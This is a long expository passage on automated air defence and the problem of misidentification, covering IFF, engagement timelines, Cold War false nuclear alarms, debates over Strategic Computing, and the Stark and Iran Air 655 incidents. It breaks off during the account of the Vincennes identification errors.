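# Weapons too fast for human direction, and the problem of mistaken identification

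## How a weapon system finds, identifies and fires at a target

Air defence means destroying aircraft and missiles before they reach their targets. Since the first computerised air defences of the 1950s, military analysts have argued that weapons are becoming too fast, too numerous and too complex for people to direct, so machines will have to do it. The best-known statement of this argument is Thomas K. Adams's 2001 article in *Parameters*, a US Army journal.

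The difficulty is identification. Over the same decades, air defenders have shot down airliners and their own side's aircraft, often in a hurry, because they mistook them for something else. A machine might have avoided the error if the crew misread correct data under pressure, but if the data were already wrong, it would probably have fired too, only sooner. So the case for delegation, which means letting a machine choose or engage targets within limits that people set beforehand, depends a good deal on what happens between the first radar echo and the launch.

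### From first echo to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other American services use different words for much the same actions.

A radar sweeps the sky and picks up an echo. This step, detection, establishes only that something is there. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one object, with a number, position, speed and height. From then on the crew works with the track and hardly ever with the object itself, but the track may not match the object. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), by Congress's former research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment, explains how this can happen. A radar may follow an aircraft from an enemy airfield until it flies so close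 to another that the two show as one echo, or until it passes behind a mountain and the radar loses it. When a clear echo returns, nobody can tell from the radar whether it comes from the same aircraft. Radar interference can also create a track where there is no object, as John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked on and off since the late 1970s with Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system.

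Hawley puts the next two questions as "What is it? Whose is it?" Classification answers the first by labeling the object an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile. Identification answers the second by labeling it friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. Official documents use these terms inconsistently. The Army manual counts nationality as part of classification, while the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) uses "classification" for the result of identifying something. The distinction matters because a wrong classification can determine the identification. An incoming ballistic missile is almost never friendly, so an operator who accepts that label has little reason to check whose it is.

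The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) adds intent as a third level. An enemy fighter may be attacking or going home, and no radar measures its intent directly.

The next step is threat evaluation, which means estimating where the object is heading and when it will arrive. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so this is mostly a matter of physics. A cruise missile can turn, so its intended target is as uncertain as that of a piloted aircraft, as Todd Kauderer pointed out in *Air-Directed Surface-to-Air Missile Study Methodology* (2000). The system or the crew then pairs the track with a launcher.

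Permission to fire also comes in stages. The Joint Chiefs distinguish between the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit a weapon (for example, to follow the track with a missile battery or send a fighter towards it) and the authority to engage it. A unit that holds the last two must still treat the decision to fire as separate. As a conflict goes on, a senior commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that a junior unit does not accidentally escalate the fighting. The Army manual, by contrast, predicts that networks of sensors and launchers will create many more chances to fire, and concludes that commanders must delegate engagement authority to the lowest level possible.

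How the crew fires depends on how much time they have. If they have enough, they fire, check the result, and fire again if the target is still flying. If they have less, they fire two missiles almost together. In a saturation attack, where more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one, a gunner may fire once at each target and turn to the next without checking for a hit.

Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort the missile in flight. A shoulder-fired Stinger homes on its target by itself once it leaves the tube, so the gunner has no further role after pulling the trigger.

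### Telling friend from enemy

The first electronic method crews use is identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator transmits a coded radio signal in the direction of the radar beam, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft transmits a coded reply. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the Mark XII system, in which the interrogator sends a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz. The gap between the pulses (3, 5 or 8 microseconds in the older military modes) determines which kind of reply the transponder gives. The reply, at 1.09 gigahertz, has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, possible replies. Airliners use the same frequencies, and military Mode 3 is the same as civilian Mode A, which air traffic controllers use to tell flights apart.

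Anyone can transmit such a simple question, so an enemy could use it to make friendly aircraft reveal themselves. Mode 4 therefore encrypts the question, sending four pulses to synchronise the clocks and then up to 32 pulses of coded data. The transponder replies only if the code is valid.

A correct Mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, though an enemy can try to record or guess one. A missing reply is only weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile. It may be an airliner, which carries no Mode 4, an ally without the equipment, or a friend with a broken set or the wrong codes. Someone may be jamming the frequency, or the pilot may have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they did this as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared the replies would give them away. The Office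 added that when one's own side controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly.

American forces knew that Mode 4 could fail. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) called it the primary means of identifying friendly platforms and listed what commanders should do when it failed: change the identification rules, redraw the zones in which missiles may fire, and rely more on data links and on the procedures for returning aircraft. The invasion of Iraq began three months later. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" there, as it had in many training exercises. Its successor, Mode 5, has a new encrypted signal. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes Mode 5 as one component of the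 identification process on Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft, so even these newer systems do not rely on it alone.

Rules about where and when to fly serve as a backup to IFF. Commanders assign friendly aircraft a corridor, a height, a heading or a time, and crews presume that any aircraft following the rules is friendly. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, they may presume an aircraft hostile if it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it. But friendly aircraft can also break the rules, as when a damaged aircraft takes the shortest route home or a pilot never received the latest plan. An enemy can also watch where friendly aircraft go and follow them in, so air forces keep moving the corridors.

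Speed and height are the easiest evidence to get, since every track already contains them. As long as the track is accurate, they make it simple to tell a ballistic missile from an airliner, but they help much less in telling an airliner from a fighter flying at the same speed and height.

Radar can help identify an aircraft as well as locate it. The spinning fan blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern characteristic of the engine type. But different aircraft can have the same engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do, and the method works only from certain angles. A radar with very short pulses can also resolve the shape of the target. An ordinary pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 metres long, so an aircraft appears as a blob, whereas pulses of a few nanoseconds would show individual surfaces. The user then needs a catalogue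 of how every potentially hostile aircraft looks from every angle. Even so, some aircraft look alike, such as the Russian Su-27 and the American F-14 when seen from head on.

Passive receivers can also help identify a target, because each type of radar and radio transmits in its own pattern. This works only if the target is transmitting, and it is harder when both sides have bought from the same manufacturers, as they had in the 1991 Gulf War.

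The aviation news site *The Aviationist* stated in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) that western militaries require pilots to identify a target by sight when other means fail. A fighter can fly alongside another aircraft to do this. A ship cannot, and a missile travelling at 300 metres per second would reach it from 10 kilometres away in 33 seconds.

Data links let one unit pass its tracks and identifications to another. A battery that cannot identify an enemy itself can receive the identification from a radar aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that large battles could saturate the networks and delay these messages. Twelve years later, the Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume units had a shared picture, when in fact the links, and the ability to match one radar's track with another's, were "simply not there".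 A Patriot battery could therefore have to operate without information from other units.

Crews combine all this in what the Joint Chiefs call an identification matrix, a logic tree that sorts each track into friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One risky shortcut is formation assessment, in which a crew applies one aircraft's identity to others flying near it. The doctrine itself calls this "guilt by association". The computers in Patriot and in Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, can also work through the tree without a person. The Joint Chiefs say that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but that it can also lead to attacks on friends and civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake.

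### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot and a person must authorise it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Both modes can use the same tracks and identifications, and the operator may sit at the same screen. If the operator fails to act because they are distracted, confused or hesitant, a system in semi-automatic mode lets the target through, while one in automatic mode fires.

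Automatic identification is separate from automatic firing, though people often confuse them. A crew can authorise every shot by hand and still rely entirely on the computer to identify the target, in which case the human decision may add very little checking. Hawley worries that the software is "brittle", meaning that it handles clear cases well and ambiguous ones unreliably. He writes that the operators have to resolve the ambiguous cases, if they have the time and expertise.

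### The time budget

How much time they have is partly a question of geometry. The earth curves, so a low missile stays below a ship's horizon until it is quite close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar at height h₁ can first detect an object at height h₂ is roughly

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where the 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. Take a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres. The result is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres.

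If the ship is to stop the missile at least 10 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second, the interceptor needs about 11 seconds to get there. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, takes 59 seconds to cover the 17.6 kilometres to the same point. That leaves about 48 seconds to classify, identify, decide and launch. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the distance in under 20 seconds, which leaves about 8. Tripling the missile's speed removes more than four-fifths of the available time because the interceptor's flight time stays the same.

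Even these figures overstate the time available, because they count from the instant the missile crosses the horizon. If the radar needs three looks four seconds apart to form a firm track, that takes eight seconds, which leaves no time against the fast missile. The chance to abort is also short, lasting at most those 11 seconds for a shot that meets its target at 10 kilometres.

A ship that waits to see its first interceptor miss before firing a second must launch the first one earlier. For the second to hit the slower missile 10 kilometres away, the ship must launch the first within about 33 seconds of the missile's appearance, which leaves no time to look at it before firing. Against the fast missile, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor when the missile was 40 kilometres away, well below the horizon, so the crew would have to fire two at once or rely on one.

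In the 8-second case, a person could probably do little of use beyond pressing a button on the computer's advice, so the argument for delegation is strongest here. But the time available depends on the height of the radar as much as on the speed of the missile. A radar in an aircraft at 5,000 metres has a horizon of about 300 kilometres, which leaves about five minutes even against the fast missile, if the radar can pick out so small an object at that range and a data link carries the track to the ship.

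Kauderer's study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory examined this arrangement for use against cruise missiles flying over land. It found that 17 things had to go right, in the correct order, for an intercept to succeed. If each went right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, an intercept would succeed about 84 times in 100. When the team presented its results, at least one general raised an organisational problem, asking who was going to let the Navy fire that far inland.

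### Two ways to be wrong

A false engagement is firing at something that is not a valid target. When the victim belongs to one's own or an allied force, it is called friendly fire, or fratricide in military reports. A missed threat is failing to fire at a real attacker. With the same evidence, a crew can reduce false engagements only by accepting more missed threats, and vice versa.

Suppose a system combines its evidence about each track into a score for how hostile it looks. Friendly aircraft score 0 on average and attackers score 3, but both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so some friendly aircraft score higher than some attackers. The commander picks a threshold, and the system fires at everything that scores above it.

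| Fire at scores above | Attackers missed | Friendly aircraft fired at | Number out of 4,000 friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 635 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 91 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 5 |

Better evidence reduces both missed attackers and mistaken fire on friends. If attackers' scores averaged 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would miss only 2% of them without firing on any more friends. Firing faster on the same scores reduces neither error, but a computer can help if it gathers more evidence in the time available.

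The last column shows the effect of the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system observes. The figure of 4,000 comes from the Defense Science Board, which compared nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 with about 41,000 coalition flights and described the ratio of friends to enemies as 4,000 to 1. The 60 Patriot units watching could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With so many more friends than enemies, even a system with an error rate that would be excellent in a laboratory still kills people by mistake.

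The threshold for firing depends on how many people each kind of error would kill. If a missed threat would kill M people and a false engagement would kill F, firing saves lives on average once the probability that the target is hostile exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose a missile would kill 100 sailors. If the target might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, the break-even probability is 2 in 102, or about 2%. If it might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the break-even probability is 200 in 300, or about 67%. This calculation leaves out the law and many other considerations, but it shows how the same information on a screen could justify firing in one place and holding fire in another.

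Commanders make a rough trade-off between friendly fire and missed attackers. When many attacks come at once, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the Joint Chiefs accept that commanders may have to settle for weaker identification and more friendly fire to reduce the risk of a "leaker", an attacker that gets through. According to *Who Goes There*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report, the danger of friendly fire is also the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders kept Patriot under a permanent order not to fire at aircraft. Friendly pilots strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times and no ground unit shot any of them down, but Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against aircraft.

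## Automated air defence and false nuclear alarms, 1950s to 1985

Speed was a reason to automate air defence from the beginning. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force needed to stop every bomber in a raid, but its crews still tracked aircraft manually. A radar operator read out a position over the telephone, and someone in another building marked it on a transparent board. When more than a few aircraft were in the sky, the positions on the board were minutes out of date.

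### What the designers automated

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, replaced the boards with computers. Radars sent their echoes over telephone lines to more than twenty direction centres, where a room-sized computer combined them into tracks. To identify a track, the staff compared it with the flight plans that pilots had filed, and if nothing matched they could send a fighter to look. An officer then chose an interceptor, and the computer worked out its course and could radio the directions directly to its autopilot. People still identified the tracks and chose the weapons. They had time to do both because a bomber crossing the radar line in the Arctic still had to fly about 2,000 kilometres over Canada, which took two and a half hours at 800 kilometres per hour.

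SAGE could not stop ballistic missiles, which would arrive in about half an hour. The Air Force completed the basic network in December 1961. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues recount in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that by then the Air Force was also settling its plans to keep fighting after an attack had destroyed SAGE.

The Army built Safeguard to shoot the missiles down. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres per second, at 23 degrees to the ground, takes about 37 seconds to descend from a height of 100 kilometres. Safeguard's short-range interceptor, Sprint, was designed to wait for part of that time, because the atmosphere slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, which helps radar tell them apart. Both Safeguard interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so the president had to authorise their use. Once he had done so, computers sorted the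 targets, assigned the interceptors and timed the launches, but officers could still order them to hold. The Army put Safeguard into service in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. Patriot's designers later reused some of its logic.

The Navy faced the same problem at shorter range. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built missiles, and other navies began looking for a last-ditch defence against such attacks. Phalanx, which American warships carried from 1980, is a six-barrelled gun with its own search and tracking radars. Its computer detects objects approaching the ship, selects the most dangerous and opens fire. It then tracks both the bullets and the target, correcting the aim until the bullets hit. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds.

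Phalanx can work in semi-automatic or automatic mode. It has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system and classifies a target by how it moves, so in automatic mode the crew has to keep friendly aircraft from approaching the ship the way a missile would.

The Navy developed Aegis to deal with the number of incoming weapons as well as their speed. It expected Soviet bombers and submarines to launch a saturation attack on its aircraft carriers. Older ships could guide missiles at only a few targets at a time, and their rotating radars took several seconds to return to the same piece of sky. USS *Ticonderoga*, the first Aegis cruiser, entered service in January 1983. Its radar had four fixed faces that steered their beams electronically and could follow more than a hundred targets.

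An Aegis crew writes rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for the kinds of track the system should act on. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018). Three of them, with increasing automation, still require a person to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that fits the rules unless the crew intervenes. The main human decision then comes before the attack, when somebody writes the rule and switches it on.

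### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had already described the danger of such an arrangement. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) argued that people could lose control of their machines because they act too slowly. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it.

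Wiener thought a stop button was not enough, because the operator also needs to know when to press it. He compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about their position. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have switched it off. If its action cannot be undone, they should be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose.

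Wiener thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Designers could train them only on war games, since getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written the checkers program that was Wiener's main example of a machine surprising its maker. He replied in *Science* that September, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

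Samuel's claim that machines have no will of their own is compatible with Wiener's warning that they can act too fast for people to correct them. A program that follows its instructions exactly can do harm before anyone notices that the instructions do not fit the situation. An example that caused no harm occurred the month after Samuel's reply.

### Moonrise over Greenland, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was supposed to give between 15 and 37 minutes' notice of an attack. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, swept the sky with two flat fans of radar pulses, one above the other, and a computer estimated the path of anything that crossed them. On 5 October 1960, within days of opening, the site set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado.

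The radar had detected the rising moon. Radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, and the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the echo seemed to come from a recent pulse and a much nearer object. Real missiles would have produced predicted impact points, and none appeared. The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false for this reason. There was other evidence against an attack. The moon took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower fan to its upper one, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

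Later accounts have added to the story of this alarm. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent, a figure that neither the Air Defense Command nor Wainstein and colleagues give. The official histories show that the site was incomplete. The plans included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but Thule opened without one for lack of money. The engineers later filtered out echoes from the moon. They also had to deal with false reports caused by passing vehicles and maintenance equipment.

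### Test data and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

By 1979 the United States also had satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch, so it could compare two unrelated kinds of evidence. NORAD's computers combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts, two for the Pentagon and one for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Some sensors also reported directly to all four posts.

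Missiles launched from submarines left the least time to respond. On 3 October 1979 a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit triggered a radar warning of such a missile off the coast of Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. He later wrote that he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

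On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Simulated attack data from a computer test had entered the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's own assessment.

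In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his message was secret and Carter could check it.

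Many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, and quotes NORAD's commander as saying that the "precise mode of failure" could not be replicated. The Air Force moved testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

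A faulty 46-cent chip in a communications link caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it showed nothing unusual, and the staff had no way to see what they were sending out.

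The most serious of these alarms came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. According to Hart and Goldwater's report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) adds that the count jumped to 200, and that in less than two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and soon afterwards another 220 that had supposedly landed already.

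The officers had reason to doubt the warning, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference, and meanwhile the airborne command post in the Pacific took off. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false warnings returned and SAC's crews started their engines again.

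Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, about one of these alarms at around three in the morning. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom first reported some 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

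Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that short flight times made a "semi-automated" warning system necessary, that the system would sometimes mislead, and that human safeguards would catch every false alert. But in both years people had a second source of data that did not pass through the faulty part. Without it, the officers at SAC would have had only the oddness of the numbers as a reason to doubt the warning. A computer with access to both sources could also have noticed the disagreement, and NORAD later added programs to check outgoing messages against the original data.

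The other safeguard was that the first response was reversible. Bombers can start their engines, or even take off, and then come back, but a ballistic missile can't be recalled. In the autumn of 1979 Odom objected to a new option in the nuclear war plan for launching missiles while under attack, writing in a memorandum that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for it (National Security Archive, 2019).

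### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer on duty in the bunker south of Moscow was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel who had helped write the instructions for the system. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only minutes to report to his superiors, who needed the remaining time to make their own decision.

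Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that operators watching the satellite's images could not see a launch. Ground radars could have confirmed an attack, but only once the missiles rose above their horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour later, and they never detected any. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached the satellite's sensors at an unlucky angle.

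Petrov's decision is better evidence for human judgment than the American cases, because he made it before radar could check the satellite warning. A program that launched whenever a satellite warning was rated highly reliable would have launched in error. Petrov admitted, however, that he had not been sure. He also could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, war would not necessarily have followed, because officers above him would still have had to act on the report, and the radars might have contradicted it in time.

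### The alarms that people caught

These cases do not show that people can be relied on to recognise a false alarm. If one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, probably nobody would be studying them now, so the cases available are all ones that somebody caught.

Even taken at face value, six false alarms without a nuclear launch are too few to show that the risk was low. Suppose that each of the six (Thule, two in 1979, two in June 1980 and the Soviet one) had the same chance *p* of ending in a launch. The chance of getting through all six is then (1 − *p*)⁶, which is still about 5% when *p* is 39%. The reasons to think the risk per alarm was much lower come mainly from how the system worked. For example, no American alarm up to October 1980 had reached the final stage of the procedure, a conference that included the president.

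The false alarms also cannot show how often the staff would have missed a real attack. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences of duty officers between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. That is about seven a day, and none concerned a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from leading the staff to miss a real attack, and the senators doubted whether the staff could have coped with one that came during the confusion over false data.

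The American alarms also came at fairly lucky times. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, has argued that they could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Petrov's alarm, however, came in 1983, when relations between the superpowers were very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

### Strategic Computing and its critics

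In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on artificial intelligence and faster computers. The plan included three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle. DARPA argued that combat was becoming too fast and complicated for commanders to manage with existing computers. Its extreme case was defence against nuclear missiles, which it expected would require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

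Earlier that year, President Reagan had called for such a defence, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. One idea was to hit the missiles while their engines were still burning. The engines burned for three to five minutes, and the Soviet Union could have shortened that time by building faster rockets.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, computer scientists and social scientists from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticised the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They accepted that weapons were leaving people less time to decide, but denied that artificial intelligence was a safe remedy. Any computer system may act inappropriately in situations its designers did not foresee, and war produces many such situations. They thought the promise of intelligent machines would give governments a false sense of security and distract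 them from reducing the time pressure itself, for instance through arms control.

In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on programs for Navy aircraft, resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. He explained why in a set of short essays. He argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software, though he did not say it was certain to fail.

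He first argued that software differs from most other engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15, but a program may work for two inputs and fail for one between them. Engineers also cannot test every case. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

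Programmers make large systems reliable by using them, finding errors and correcting them. Parnas pointed out that this would not work for missile defence. The designers would not know exactly what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, the enemy would be destroying parts of the network during the battle, and nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test. The first real use would be over within an hour or so, too soon for anyone to repair the program.

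Others on the panel disagreed. Their report, which the Pentagon received at the end of 1985, recommended dividing the defence into loosely connected parts, so that engineers could test each one separately and a failure in one would not bring down the rest. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network, which was huge and very reliable even though nobody had tested it as a whole before using it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the telephone companies had decades of ordinary calls from which to find their mistakes, and no one was trying to destroy the exchanges while hiding real calls among decoys. Dividing the system makes testing easier, but the parts would still have to share tracking data, and the false alarms of 1980 came from a faulty link between computers that were working correctly.

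Parnas's objection applies less strongly to a weapon such as Phalanx, because the Navy can fire it at target drones as often as it likes, under conditions close to those of a real attack. These trials do not test identification, however, since everyone on the range knows that the object flying at the ship is a target.

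## The attack on USS Stark and the downing of Iran Air 655, 1987 and 1988

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did not defend themselves against an Iraqi aircraft, and 37 sailors died. On 3 July 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's response to the attack on *Stark* probably contributed to the downing of the airliner.

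Both ships were in the Gulf because of the war between Iran and Iraq, which had begun in 1980. From 1984 the two countries also attacked merchant ships there. By June 1987 they had hit 248, and Iraq was responsible for 153 of these attacks, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

### The missed threat

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of an American radar aircraft told *Stark* that an Iraqi jet was flying down the Gulf. *Stark*'s crew followed its track for most of an hour and knew its type and nationality, but misjudged its intent. Iraqi pilots often flew this route to attack ships trading with Iran, and had never attacked an American ship.

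The crew radioed the approaching jet twice and got no answer. Its pilot fired two Exocet missiles, from roughly 40 and 28 kilometres away, and a lookout saw the first only seconds before it hit. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. In automatic mode it might have fired at the missiles without anyone guessing the pilot's intentions, although the ship's own superstructure may have blocked its aim. But the crew would have had to leave it in that mode every night, in an area where friendly aircraft were also flying.

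Iraq apologised and said that its pilot had taken the frigate for an Iranian tanker. If so, the pilot also made an identification error that evening.

### New instructions for captains

The rules of engagement had already allowed *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, to fire in self-defence. The Navy relieved him of command and reprimanded him, and he retired early.

The rules then became more explicit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. He wrote that captains did not have to wait until somebody shot at them, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". The United States also warned airlines that aircraft that failed to answer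 its warships could be at risk.

Other orders affected identification directly. Crews had to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" before they had any other evidence about it. An order from 1986 warned that the most serious danger was a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to behave normally. A crew that took this literally could hardly clear any aircraft, since flying normally would not rule out an attack. Captains still needed a positive identification before declaring an aircraft hostile, unless it showed hostile intent.

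### The gunboats and the airliner

On the morning of 3 July, the captain of *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, had a helicopter watching Iranian gunboats that were threatening merchant ships. At about 09:45 Iranian time, the helicopter's crew reported that a boat had fired at them. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's director of history writes that the boat had fired a burst of ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning (Cox, 2018). Rogers headed for the boats at full speed with a frigate, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, and both ships crossed into Iranian waters. When two of the boats turned towards them, Rogers asked his admiral for permission to fire. Cox writes that the admiral agreed without knowing where the ships were. The ships opened fire at 10:13.

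Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Its route led towards the gunfight. *Vincennes*'s radar detected it 87 kilometres away, and the crew labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as their orders required.

The airliner's transponder sent a civilian reply, code 6760 in Mode 3, from take-off until the missiles hit. Military aircraft can also use that mode, so the reply did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. The petty officer in charge of identification looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. The flight was due to leave at 09:50 and left 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the battle, was dark, and that the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai caused confusion.

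At about 10:20 the petty officer's IFF display showed another reply, in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. The code was 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The petty officer had selected the airliner on his screen while it was over the airport, but the IFF set's range gate, the band of distance from which it accepted replies, stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so the ship could receive a reply from a parked aircraft.

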